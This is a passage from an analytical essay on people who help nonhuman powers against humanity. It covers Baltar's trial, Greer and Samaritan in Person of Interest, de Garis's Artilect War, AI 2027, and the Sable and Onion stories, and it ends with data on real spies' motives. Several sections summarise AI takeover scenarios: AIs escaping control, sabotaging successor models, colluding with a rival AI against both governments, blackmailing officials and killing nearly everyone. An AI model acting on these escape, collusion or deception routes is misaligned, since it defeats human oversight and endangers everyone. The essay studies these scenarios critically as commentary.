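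Gaeta survives because Thrace happens to taunt him with the fact that clears him in front of Tyrol, the only judge who recognises it. The Circle could have avoided the mistake by asking Gaeta, in Tyrol's presence, how he had contacted the resistance. Gaeta died in an early draft, but the writer, Mark Verheiden, decided that viewers wouldn't believe it.

Zarek tells Roslin that he wanted to spare her months of public trials that would tear the fleet apart. She takes over as president, pardons "every human being in this Fleet" and announces a truth and reconciliation commission. Baltar is on a Cylon ship at the time, so the pardon as worded doesn't cover him.

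### Why the court acquits Baltar

After the humans recapture Baltar, they try him before five ship captains. Roslin picks the captains by lot, and one of them is William Adama, *Galactica*'s commander. The prosecutor, Didi Cassidy, refuses Roslin's request to charge Baltar with conspiring with the Cylons. Her case is about his presidency, and she opens by stating that 5,197 people died or went missing on New Caprica, about one in ten of the surviving humans.

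Jammer's Reviews, a critic's site, finds the number less persuasive than the reply by Baltar's lawyer, Romo Lampkin, who attacks the "justice of the mob" and argues that surrender was the only alternative to death. The reviewer thinks Cassidy should have emphasised Baltar's decision to colonise the planet. That was certainly a terrible decision, but a majority voted for it, and it was bad judgment rather than treason.

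The prosecution's own witnesses weaken its case. Tigh arrives drunk, and Lampkin gets him to admit that he killed Ellen, whose death he blames on Baltar. Gaeta, whom the Circle nearly executed because it got the facts wrong, lies to get Baltar executed. He swears that Baltar signed the death list willingly, though he saw Baltar refuse until he was held at gunpoint.

Moore had planned stronger evidence for the trial. In an earlier version of the story, which he describes in Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:Crossroads, Part I*, the defence obtains a videotape of Baltar shooting colonists during a famine, and it emerges that he was killing to prevent something worse. Moore dropped the idea after the director, Michael Rymer, objected that viewers had no stake in an event they had never seen. The broadcast trial therefore focuses on the surrender and the signature, over which Baltar had the least control.

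Lee Adama, the admiral's son, has joined the defence and makes the winning argument from the witness stand. He lists serious offences that the fleet has forgiven, including his own shooting down of a civilian ship and his command of one of the warships that abandoned New Caprica. He says the survivors forgive one another because there are too few of them to do otherwise. He concludes that they want to make an exception of Baltar because they dislike him and are ashamed of what happened on the planet. The judges acquit Baltar by three votes to two, with Lee's father in the majority.

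Lee's argument shows that convicting Baltar would be unfair if others had done things as bad and gone free, not that Baltar did nothing wrong. One could answer that a president has duties that a policeman or a pilot doesn't, and that it is reasonable to prosecute only leaders. But the same people had already pardoned everyone who chose to arrest their neighbours, which makes it awkward to execute Baltar for what he did at gunpoint.

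David Eick, Moore's fellow executive producer, offered a less convincing defence in the Los Angeles Times. He pointed out that many of those convicted after the Second World War had pushed papers and set train schedules, and said that likewise "Baltar's hands were tied." But since those people were convicted, the comparison helps Baltar only if he had less choice than they did. He clearly had less choice when he signed, but this is much less clear for the months he spent in office.

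Academics have mainly treated the trial as a question of law. In an interview with Moore and Eick, the law professors Solove, Desai and Hoffman compare the acquittal with South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which they describe as examining something without prosecuting it. Roslin's commission resembles the South African one more closely, since Baltar's accusers prosecuted him and would have killed him if they had won. Moore told them that the fleet's justice changed as the initial panic wore off, and that by the time of the trial the writers felt an improvised tribunal was no longer adequate.

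The court never hears about the defence mainframe. Much later, wounded and on morphine, Baltar tells Roslin about his part in the original attack. She decides to let him bleed to death, then changes her mind and saves him.

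## The servants of Samaritan in Person of Interest

John Greer is the chief villain of the later seasons of the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016). Unlike Gaius Baltar, who serves the Cylons without ever wanting them to win, Greer wants a computer, Samaritan, to govern humanity, and he spends years arranging it. Few of the people he needs would agree to that, so he lets most of them believe they are buying a security system or fighting one.

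Jonathan Nolan's series begins with a different computer, the Machine. Harold Finch, a secretive programmer, built it for the American government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It reads surveillance feeds and predicts violence. The government wants only the warnings about terrorism, so Finch and John Reese, a former CIA agent, try to prevent the ordinary murders. The Machine gives them a Social Security number, and they work out whether its owner will be the killer or the victim.

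Finch limited the Machine because it frightened him. Among other things, he made it erase its memory every night. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, he tells Greer that the Machine's abilities grew faster than he could predict, and that he feared it might decide humanity was irrelevant.

The second computer, Samaritan, has no such limits. Finch's old friend Arthur Claypool wrote it for a government project. In the episode recapped in MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2025), Finch insists that Congress shut the project down in 2005. He persuades Claypool to destroy the surviving drives, but a man posing as a bank manager has already replaced them with fakes and kept the real ones for Greer. Greer later tells Finch that he plans to celebrate Samaritan's brilliance and has no intention of muzzling or controlling it.

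### What Greer learned at MI6

In 1973 Greer is a young officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, with orders to kill a Soviet agent in London named Oleg Luski. Luski shoots Greer's partner. Before Greer can kill him, Luski says that he has been working for Greer's superior, Blackwood, and that Blackwood serves the KGB. Greer lets Luski go. He shoots Blackwood in his office, burns his own file and leaves the service.

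Before he fires, Greer tells Blackwood that the "invisible lines" between nations will soon disappear. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's page on *The Cold War*, the episode with these flashbacks, he comes to see "King and country" as an illusion and loyalty as something anyone can buy. His conclusion is at first only about states, whereas Ye Wenjie drew one about the whole species from her father's death.

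Greer's motive begins as a grievance, but he takes his revenge on Blackwood almost immediately, so revenge can't explain what he is still doing forty years later. By then an ideology keeps him going, which fits Burkett's doubts about revenge as a lasting motive.

By then Greer runs Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, and treats states as customers. According to TV Tropes, a reader-written catalogue of storytelling devices, Decima works for China's Ministry of State Security, but Greer also has his people attack one of the ministry's sites to recover a laptop, and they kill everyone there.

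He applies the lesson about loyalty to his own staff too. Each Decima agent has an insurance policy that pays the family if the agent dies in an "accident" but not if an enemy captures him. One of these agents jumps off a roof after Reese and his colleague Sameen Shaw corner him there and say they only want to talk.

### The case for government by machine

Greer explains himself mostly to Finch, whom he holds prisoner in an empty office building. His argument runs roughly as follows:

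1. People need somebody to impose order on them, or they will destroy themselves.
2. Governments can't do it, because their alliances are illusions and their servants have a price.
3. An AI can do it, because it decides by pure logic.
4. Nobody should restrain the AI, since whoever held the controls would bring the old faults back.

He doesn't spell out the last premise, but he needs something like it to justify leaving Samaritan without a master.

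The first premise is true in a weak sense, since most people want police and courts, but it doesn't follow that they need a single ruler whom they can't remove. To support the second premise, Greer can point to Blackwood and to the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities that Greer lived through as a child. The Blitz is good evidence that states do terrible things. Blackwood is weaker evidence, because he betrayed one state to another, which presumably got what it wanted from him.

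The third premise is the most doubtful. Samaritan has no use for a bribe, but an incorruptible ruler can still want something terrible. Logic helps it reach a goal but doesn't determine which goal it has. Greer doesn't appear to know what Samaritan's goals are. When it comes fully online, it asks for his commands, and he replies, "what, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" He has already handed over power by the time he asks. Ye inferred the Trisolarans' morals from their technology, and Greer similarly infers that Samaritan will be just because it is intelligent.

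Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina* quotes his prediction that life will come to resemble Greek myth, with "a pantheon of super-intelligent beings" using human agents to meddle in people's affairs. This is an odd vision for someone who admires logic, because the Greek gods were jealous and quarrelsome, and mortals who got involved in their disputes often suffered for it.

Samaritan makes its own case a few months after it comes online. It takes control of New York for 48 hours, according to Apple TV's official synopsis of *The Cold War*. At first the trains run smoothly and crime almost vanishes, partly because Samaritan's operatives execute suspects without trial. One of them, Jeremy Lambert, talks an abused wife out of killing her husband and then poisons him. When the Machine still refuses to negotiate, Samaritan makes private information public, snarls traffic and lets crime surge.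 By the end of the episode, it is inside the New York Stock Exchange's computers, preparing a market crash.

The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest*, a review of the episode, calls these tactics "a well-crafted argument" that Samaritan deserves to win. They are persuasive as a threat, but Samaritan causes the disorder itself, so the second day shows only that it can hurt the city. The first day supports the argument better, since some New Yorkers would put up with a lot in return for safe streets, though perhaps fewer would if they knew about the executions. The Machine replies that, unlike Samaritan, it was built with a "moral code."

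Critics disagree about whether Greer believes any of this. Mark, in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’*, says Greer isn't interested in a more peaceful world and simply wants control. That fits the way he uses people, but obeying Samaritan is a strange way to seek control. The A.V. Club's reviewer suggests that Greer would only have shifted his allegiance from a human to an AI, which may be good enough for him after his experience of humans. This seems closer to the truth, since Greer apparently still wanted to serve something after Blackwood destroyed his faith in his country.

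### How the officials come to switch it on

Samaritan can't watch anyone without the government's surveillance feeds. Congressman Roger McCourt agrees to help Decima get them in return for stock market tips. The Machine sends Finch's team his number, and they protect him until they learn about the deal. They realise the Machine probably wants them to kill him. Reese and Shaw are willing, but Finch can't accept this, and the team has to flee from the authorities, leaving McCourt alive. Soon afterwards, Senator Ross Garrison allows a 24-hour trial of Samaritan, and Greer's first order to it is to find Finch.

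Greer has meanwhile been preparing a reason for the government to want Samaritan permanently. Vigilance is a violent group opposed to state surveillance, led by a man who calls himself Peter Collier. Four years earlier, federal agents arrested Collier's brother because surveillance photographs showed him with a man whose cousin belonged to a terrorist group. The brother knew the man from Alcoholics Anonymous and was helping him stay sober. The brother killed himself in jail. Greer then texted Collier anonymously, offering to tell him what had really happened, recruited him into Vigilance, and later pressed him to do more.

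Vigilance blacks out New York, kidnaps several officials along with Finch and Greer, and broadcasts a trial of the government. Collier believes the whole world is watching, but Greer later tells him that the broadcast had only one viewer. A bomb in the basement is wired to explode when the power returns, and Decima's gunmen try to kill the man trying to disarm it. The explosion kills everyone still in the building. Garrison sees it and authorises Samaritan, Greer has Collier shot, and the police hunt down and kill the members of Vigilance whom Samaritan identifies.

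The wiki credits Nolan with the idea of making Vigilance a Decima plot. That plot twist makes Collier one of the most deceived helpers in this kind of story. He hates surveillance for a good reason, but everything he does to fight it makes officials more willing to accept the most powerful surveillance system ever built.

The officials know more than Collier does, but too little to be defectors. Greer offers Garrison a deal in which the government gives Decima the National Security Agency's feeds, while Decima keeps control of Samaritan and sends back whatever matters. If there is a scandal over civil liberties, the government can deny knowledge and Decima will take the blame. Garrison then needs the support of Control, the official who runs the government's side of the Machine programme and is known publicly only by that title. She wins over a presidential adviser, Manuel Rivera, by describing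 his children's school and telling him that the programme prevented an attack near it.

None of them thinks they are choosing a new ruler. Like the people in "To Serve Man", they know roughly what they are dealing with but not its purpose, so they fail the third condition. Garrison is the hardest to excuse, because he preserves his deniability by choosing not to find things out. But he wants to avoid knowing how Samaritan spies on Americans, and doesn't seem to suspect that it might govern them. He is guilty of trading away their privacy, and McCourt is guilty of taking a bribe.

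Greer does know. He expects Samaritan to rule people who haven't consented to it, and the bombing shows what he will do to bring that about. That makes him a much clearer case of betrayal than Stormgren in *Childhood's End*.

Control is a deceived official who turns against Samaritan when she learns more. TV Tropes describes her as disgusted with her partners for dealing with Greer at all. A year later she finds evidence that Samaritan plans to attack the Supreme Court, and tries to stop it. The evidence is a test of her loyalty. She had thought of Samaritan as a tool she commanded, but by the time she investigates, it has its own armed operatives, who kill two of her agents and take her prisoner.

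### A puzzle with a job at the end

Samaritan also recruits people without Greer's help. In the 2014 episode "Nautilus", Finch follows a young mathematician, Claire Mahoney, as she races around New York solving a series of puzzles marked with a spiral shell. Person of Interest Wiki's *Claire Mahoney* describes her as a prodigy who once beat three chess computers at the same time. Her parents died in a road accident the year before, and she has since given up chess and started skipping classes.

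The puzzles lead Claire to steal files from Silverpool, a private military company that is secretly building a rival threat-detection system. Its men try to kill her and corner her on the roof where the last clue takes her. Someone shoots them, and she receives a message from Samaritan on a mobile phone, promising to protect her. Samaritan leaks the files to the press, and the scandal ends the rival system. By stealing the files, Claire has greatly helped Samaritan before learning that she is working for it.

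The Nautilus puzzles test whether a player is clever enough to finish and reckless enough to keep going, and Claire threatens supposed competitors with a gun before she has any idea what the prize is. The puzzles contain nothing about Samaritan, unlike the ETO's game, which wins sympathy for Trisolaris. The A.V. Club describes the contest as a tool for finding "capable, obedient henchmen". SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2014) puts more weight on Claire's search for meaning, and both readings seem right. MICE has no category for someone who has lost her family and wants her life to have meaning. Ideology is the closest, but Claire has none when she starts.

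When she returns a few months later, she asks Finch for help, saying that Samaritan's work has killed civilians and that she has run away with some of its code. A sniper shoots her as they talk, which makes the story more convincing. It is a trap, and she takes Finch at gunpoint to a school that Samaritan runs, where she shows him how well the children are learning, hoping he will join. By now she is a defector, and the cover story counts against her because she could hardly have invented it without understanding why a decent person would leave.

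Other contest winners never get to decide. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Cast and Characters*, Yasin Said and his friends wrote complicated code for what they thought was a multinational company. Samaritan then framed them as terrorists, and Control's team killed them. Said escaped to Canada, where Control tracked him down and shot him even after he had explained. Greer turned against MI6 because a superior had secretly used his own people for somebody else's purposes, and Samaritan does the same to both Said and Control in this one operation.

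### How Samaritan treats Greer

Samaritan labels most of its operatives as numbered assets, such as Lambert, who is Asset 401. Greer has the label "Primary" and keeps his position for two years, better treatment than the Trisolarans give anyone in the ETO.

Greer dies in the second-to-last episode, in June 2016. Finch has got into Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency, with a virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. Finch must speak a password to start it. Greer's people catch him, and Greer tries once more to win him over. Finch refuses, but the conversation convinces Greer that only Finch can start the virus. Greer then locks himself in a room with Finch, and Samaritan removes the oxygen. Greer suffocates, but the Machine helps Finch get out alive.

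Greer shuts the door himself and stays inside, and Samaritan goes along with it. Samaritan therefore doesn't simply discard him, as the Trisolarans discard Ye. A believer in King and country might once have wanted such a loyal death, though a spy with Greer's history might have noticed how little Samaritan lost by it.

The sacrifice is also based on a mistake. The Machine already knows the password and can imitate Finch's voice, so killing Finch would not have made Samaritan safe. Greer wanted a ruler that would reason better than people do, but Samaritan let him die for a plan that couldn't have worked. Finch then says the password, knowing that it will destroy the Machine, his own creation, too.

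### Root

Another AI in the series, the Machine, also has a worshipper. Root, a hacker and contract killer, believes it is a god. She starts as a villain, but the series comes to treat her as a heroine. At the end of the first season, she kidnaps Finch because she wants to find the Machine and set it free, and Microsoft's official episode description calls her his "hacker nemesis".

Root is about as devoted to the Machine as Greer is to Samaritan. By the third season the Machine gives her orders directly, and she obeys without needing reasons. In one episode it sends her and Reese to wait for a man in a coffee house, and when Reese asks who he is, she cheerfully admits she has no idea. She also thinks the team should have killed McCourt: "Any chance we had of stopping it ended when we didn't kill the congressman."

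Sympathy explains part of the difference. Root is funny, she falls in love with Shaw, and the A.V. Club's reviewer picks out Amy Acker, who plays her, as the best thing in "The Cold War". Claire is talented and solitary, rather like a younger Root, but the script doesn't make her likeable in the same way, and Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2014) found her rude and hard to care about. But sympathy can't explain all of it, since Root kidnaps people and shoots them in the knees, and viewers could easily have gone on hating her.

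The limits that Finch put on the Machine only partly explain why it is safe. By the time Root works for it, the Machine has found a way to keep its memories and has moved itself out of the government's reach. Root had wanted it free from the beginning. If the limits were what made the Machine safe, trying to remove them would make her as dangerous as Greer.

The series also gives plenty of evidence of how the two AIs behave. The Machine spends years helping Finch's team save strangers. In "The Cold War", Samaritan asks the Machine whether it would give its life for its human agents, and later that season the Machine gives up its location so that Samaritan's people will spare Finch and Root. The Machine also lets people refuse. It leaves the decision to start the virus to Finch, though it could have started it itself, and it let the team refuse to kill McCourt. That refusal had disastrous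 consequences, so leaving the choice to humans isn't obviously safer in every case, but it means that someone can still correct the Machine if it is wrong. Samaritan's people have no comparable freedom, as Control finds out.

Because of this, Root doesn't meet the fourth condition. By the time she is working for the Machine, she has no good reason to expect it to enslave or kill humanity. She knew far less when she kidnapped Finch. Her plan to free a mind she had never met was about as reckless as Case's help for Wintermute, and her choice of god was mostly luck. She deserves some credit for staying afterwards among people who argued with her, and for her answer when Finch asks whether he should rejoin the fight against Samaritan. She reminds him of what he taught the Machine, that people make their own choices, which Greer would not have done.

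The writers seem to agree. Two episodes before Greer dies, one of Samaritan's operatives kills Root as she is getting Finch away, and the Machine adopts her voice. While Finch hesitates over the virus, the Machine uses that voice to show him how the world would have turned out if he had never built the Machine. This isn't neutral evidence, because the Machine is trying to persuade him, though it is arguing for its own destruction. In that world Samaritan exists anyway, and Root works for Greer. When Senator Garrison starts to worry about what Samaritan is for, Greer sends Root to kill him.

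## Takeover scenarios written by AI researchers

In *Person of Interest*, John Greer wants a machine to rule, and he deceives almost everyone whose help he needs. People who study AI have also written takeover stories, as warnings or as arguments. In *AI 2027*, one of the best-known recent ones, the machine takes over even though the story has no one like Greer. An older story by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis has millions of believers, and de Garis admits to being half a believer himself.

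### Cosmists and Terrans

In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), de Garis called for a world conference on the "artilect", an artificial intellect that might replace humans as the dominant species. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity will split over whether to build such machines, and that the two sides will fight a war late this century that kills billions.

His forecast is weak. He estimates the death toll by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He bases the artilect's superiority on how fast it could process bits compared with a human brain, though he admits that supercomputers already come close to the brain's rate without being intelligent. His account of why people would take sides is more interesting.

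The Cosmists want to build artilects. They think human life is short and its concerns "pathetic in comparison" with a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and they want something to exist that can understand and explore it. Most of them have no religion but still feel religious impulses, and building a god satisfies these. De Garis also gives the Cosmists arguments that have nothing to do with wanting artilects: that curiosity is in our genes, that intelligent robots will become the world's largest industry, and that the American and Chinese defence ministries can't risk falling behind each other. These are reasons to think nobody will stop the machines, and they could persuade a general or an investor with no interest in gods.

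Unlike the founders of the ETO, the Cosmists have no grievance against humanity. They most resemble the Redemptionists, who worship the Trisolarans, but the Cosmists have to build the being they worship.

Whether the Cosmists are defectors depends on how likely they think the catastrophe is. They act freely and know that an artilect would be far stronger than people. They also accept that it might exterminate everyone, but de Garis never says how probable this is. A Cosmist who puts the risk at one in a million is gambling with other people's lives, as Case does in *Neuromancer*, but probably doesn't meet the fourth condition, which requires good reason to expect serious harm. It would be strange not to count a Cosmist who puts the risk at one in two and goes ahead as a defector.

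De Garis's own audiences give reason to doubt one answer he might make, that human nature will lead others to build artilects whatever he does. At the end of his talks he asks them whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe it out. The vote usually falls between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against. These audiences are hardly a fair sample of humanity, but if about half of them would rather not build artilects, curiosity can't be as irresistible as the Cosmists claim.

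The Terrans want to stop the Cosmists, mainly to ensure that the species survives. They think the Cosmists are selfish for risking everyone's lives, including those of people who never agreed to it. They also feel a visceral horror at the thought of their children turning into something alien. This sets them against a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become gods themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs argue that if everyone did this there would be nothing left to fight about, but Terrans see an advanced Cyborg as just another artilect.

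The Terrans have to act before an artilect exists, because it would easily defeat them. So they plan to seize the world government and kill a few million Cosmists and Cyborgs to save billions of people. The Cosmists have been reading the Terrans' arguments and have armed themselves. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay that makes the same case, says the Cosmists will anticipate the Terrans' "murderous hatred".

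The people most loyal to humanity therefore start the killing, before any artilect has harmed anyone. Their calculation also fails if de Garis is right that the war would kill billions of the people they meant to save. A Terran who believed him would have to argue that billions of deaths are still better than extinction. That may be true, but it is much harder to act on than a plan to sacrifice a few million.

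When de Garis summarised the book in 2008, he was directing the "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University, a four-year attempt to build an artificial brain from 15,000 neural-network modules on a budget of three million yuan, a little over $400,000. He writes that technologists are "creating the problem" and gives his own project as an example. He calls himself "highly ambivalent", awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the war. In 2000 he told the Discovery Channel that he was glad he would die peacefully in his bed, but that the war would probably destroy his grandchildren.

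A small research project in 2008 was no threat to anyone, and he was warning people about where such work might lead. Both facts count against calling this hypocrisy. His case shows that someone can do a Cosmist's work while having a Terran's fears. MICE lists only reasons for betraying, so it leaves out a strong reason against betrayal that a person feels but doesn't act on.

### The helpers in *AI 2027*

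*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain and the AIs it builds. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo and his colleagues present the story as their best guess about how events might go. They wrote one ending in which humans stay in control and another, the "race" ending, in which they lose it.

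The traitors in the story work for China, not for a machine against humanity. Chinese intelligence has had spies inside OpenBrain for years and eventually steals one of its models. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that many of these spies are coerced, for example because they have families in China. The last spy isn't a Chinese national. He may have been blackmailed, may sympathise with the Chinese Communist Party, or may be mistaken about who is getting his secrets.

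The American government tightens security in response, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some of its staff, including AI safety sympathisers who it fears might talk to the press. A loyalty check aimed at a human enemy therefore removes some of the people most likely to object to the AI.

By the autumn of 2027, Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and has developed aims that conflict with the company's. Researchers find signs of this, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government and the company set up an Oversight Committee, and the researchers warn it of a serious chance of an AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

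Those six people come closest to being defectors. They could have refused, and experts had told them what might happen. But Ye Wenjie's warning came from one of the aliens and was unambiguous, whereas the committee has a memo, some ambiguous test results and colleagues who disagree about them. *AI 2027* says that OpenBrain's leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" by a few quick fixes, which suggests that some of them would rather not look closely. The rule for helpers who avoid finding out might apply to one or two of them. The rest seem to believe sincerely that losing to China is the greater danger, and their vote gives them a lead in the race and lets them keep their jobs for a while.

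After that, the AI wins support mostly by being useful. Its successor, Agent-5, advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, and passes favours between them. Losing it would feel to them like working without a laptop "plus being abandoned by your best friend". Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it might blackmail "an especially recalcitrant official" if it were sure of not getting caught. That official is the only human in the race ending who might knowingly serve the AI against other people, and he would do so under threat, possibly without learning who made it.

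Millions of others work for wages. The AI plans new industrial zones, and displaced workers move there for huge salaries and shares in the business. It instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and the earliest become trillionaires. Most people get a generous basic income. They receive everything the AI has promised them until mid-2030, when it kills nearly everyone.

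No human in the race ending knowingly sides with the AI against humanity out of a desire for it to win. DeepCent's AI is the ally that understands what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs have different aims but agree to support each other against the humans, and they present their bargain to both governments as a peace treaty.

At the end of the takeover scenario in *AI 2027*, humanlike creatures engineered by the AI sit in offices and excitedly approve of its work. *AI 2027* describes them as being to humans "what corgis are to wolves". Wells's artilleryman thought the Martians would keep some people as pets and teach them tricks, but he assumed they would have to use people who were already alive.

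### Sable and Onion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, put a story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, describes a shorter version of the story. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have skipped the period in which Sable builds up its power. The decisive human help in that version is one instruction from a company to its own product. Galvanic would not know what it was helping, and would presumably want only a better model to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a slower course of events because readers would have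 found a sudden leap less plausible, and because they wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

If they are right about the options, no particular helper matters much, because the AI could replace somebody who refused a bribe with somebody it had fooled. *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the website, accepts that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. This makes the argument awkward to test, because if a critic shows that one kind of person wouldn't cooperate, a defender can point to another kind who would. That reply is fair if the routes are independent. But if most of them rely on people carrying out odd requests without asking who is behind them, teaching people to ask would close many routes at once.

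In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, the Polish economist Jakub Growiec imagines an OpenAI agent called Onion that values human welfare, according to a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong. Onion secretly escapes human control and sabotages rival projects, including the model that OpenAI intends as its successor. Once it controls the world, it announces itself as a benevolent dictator and works to reduce war and crime, and then to improve economic growth.

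In the summary, Onion has no knowing human accomplice. It takes over in secret, so the public cannot side with it until it has won. OpenAI helps unknowingly by building Onion, which it expects to be a product. Anyone who worked for Onion after the announcement would be a borderline case, like Stormgren in *Childhood's End*.

### Does a machine need willing defectors?

The AI in *AI 2027* needs people to give it permission, build things for it and leave it switched on. The committee, the workers and the officials do this without sharing its aims. They only have to believe that it is safe and useful, which is much easier than believing that humanity deserves to lose.

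Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that even a superintelligent AI could talk a typical person into betraying his country, so their plot doesn't depend on it. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because many important people already wanted to trust the AI. This is a claim about their own story and doesn't prove that real officials would behave the same way, but it assumes very little about them.

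An organised fifth column can also be a liability, because the police can infiltrate it and its factions can turn on each other, as happened to the ETO. A construction worker who thinks he is building a factory can't reveal a conspiracy he doesn't know about. Wintermute's hired crew were also unaware of the plot at first.

The Trisolarans were four light-years away and needed somebody on Earth. Agent-4 starts out inside the company it is working against, where 300,000 copies of it are running, about a thousand times the number of ETO members who gathered at the chemical plant. The fifth column in this story is software. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Sable also runs as many separate copies in their video version of the story, whereas the book has one unified mind.

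*AI 2027* lacks human believers in the AI's cause, but this is weak evidence that a real AI could do without them. A story written as a warning works better if it doesn't depend on a human villain, since readers could otherwise conclude that AI companies only need to vet their staff more carefully. *AI 2027* also acknowledges that claims about superhuman persuasion put readers off. A screenwriter, by contrast, needs a character like Greer to explain the machine's case out loud.

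There is also a good argument that willing insiders would make a difference, because people who help out of a mistaken belief may stop when they discover the mistake. In *Person of Interest*, Control turns against Samaritan once she suspects what it is planning. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo brings Agent-4 within two votes of being shut off, whereas a believer who read the same memo would have kept quiet about it.

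Such a person could also sit on the committee. Nobody knows how many of the people eligible for it privately think that AI should replace humanity, as some real technologists do, and would act on that belief. If it were one in twenty, a committee of ten chosen at random would include at least one of them about 40 per cent of the time. He could hide his views and say, as his honest colleagues did, that the evidence was inconclusive and that China was catching up. He wouldn't have to convert anybody, and his vote might be enough in a close decision.

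A willing ally could offer protection as well. American officials in *AI 2027* worry less about an escaped AI acting alone than about one with a hostile government's support. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied himself with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and returned with a mostly native army to destroy the capital. The philosopher in *The Three-Body Problem* who defends the Spanish conquest doesn't mention these allies, who would have interested his listeners.

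The Tlaxcalans knew whom they were helping, and the Spanish conquest might well have failed without such allies. But they were at war with the Aztecs and had no reason to think of themselves and the Aztecs as one side. Similarly, a government that sheltered an American AI would probably think it was defeating America rather than betraying humanity. It would be a willing ally without being a Cosmist, and whether it counted as a defector would depend on what it had reason to expect the AI to do.

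The helper's motive may hardly matter if they only have to provide access once. *AI 2027* says that the insider who made China's theft of the model possible could be "friendly, coerced, or unwitting". A believer is more useful to a machine that needs help for years, or to one that has no money or reputation yet and that people could still easily switch off.

OpenBrain's safety team has evidently thought about people who might want to free an AI. To see how an earlier model behaves when it believes nobody is watching, the team invents an AI rights activist who has got into the building and wants to set it free. Apart from him, the story has no would-be liberators.

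## The stories tested against real spies and wartime collaborators

Most defectors in these stories help a nonhuman power out of conviction, worship or a wish to stay alive. The table compares the main defectors and two borderline cases.

| Who defects | What they know | Main motive | Reward | How the power treats them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye Wenjie, *The Three-Body Problem* | The aliens will conquer Earth | Belief that only outsiders can reform humanity | Command of the ETO | Stops sending messages, then calls humans bugs |
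| Mike Evans and the Adventists | More about the aliens than anyone else does | Wish to see humanity destroyed | Nothing beyond the cause | The same |
| The Redemptionists | A sympathetic, censored account | Worship | Contact with their "Lord" | The same |
| The Survivors | The invaders will probably win | Safety for their descendants | A hope that nobody can enforce | The same |
| Earth Security Force, *Death's End* | At first a harsh resettlement, later mass killing | Food and safety | Both, until the invasion fails | Hires them, then leaves them unprotected |
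| The Sect, *The Fall of Colossus* | The machine kills people and experiments on them | Worship, mixed with fear and ambition | Status and some protection | Relies on them as police |
| Case, *Neuromancer* (borderline) | His employer is an AI with unknown aims | Repaired nerves, which he could lose again | A large sum and a cure | Pays in full |
| Gaius Baltar, *Battlestar Galactica* | Nothing at first, later whom he is helping | Vanity and fear | His life and an empty presidency | Forces him to sign at gunpoint |
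| Jammer, *Battlestar Galactica* | The occupiers jail and shoot people | Protecting his neighbours | Very little | Refuses to release a friend's wife |
| John Greer, *Person of Interest* | Samaritan will rule without consent | Belief in government by machine | A privileged position | Lets him die for a mistaken plan |
| Claire Mahoney, *Person of Interest* | Nothing at first, later that Samaritan kills | Wanting her life to have meaning | Protection and a place to belong | Has her lure others |
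| The Cosmists, *The Artilect War* | Artilects might exterminate humanity | Awe | A god they have built | Unknown |
| Committee majority, *AI 2027* (borderline) | A disputed warning | Fear of losing to China | Their jobs, for a while | Kills nearly everyone |

Case is the only one who ends up with a large sum of money. Real spies go after money much more often.

### Americans who spied

Money was the only or main motive for almost half of the 209 people in the largest public study of American spies. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) analysed cases from 1947 to 2015 for PERSEREC, a Department of Defense research centre. Most of the 209 had been convicted. The others include people who fled, killed themselves before trial or made a deal with prosecutors, if the evidence against them was clear.

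Herbig's team worked mainly from press reports, court papers and books. Coders gave each person one main motive, and sometimes a second and third. Herbig calls this ranking subjective and warns that spies often describe their intentions generously after an arrest. "Divided loyalties", her category closest to ideology, means putting another country or cause before the United States. "Ingratiation" means spying to please somebody, often a lover, relative or friend.

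| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement, usually with a job | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All spies | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Wanting money is not the same as getting it. In the latest period 68 per cent of the spies received no payment.

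By then divided loyalties were almost as common a motive as money. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication help people keep foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. She also counts more kinds of offence than she used to, including leaks and illegal exports, so part of the change comes from her broader definition.

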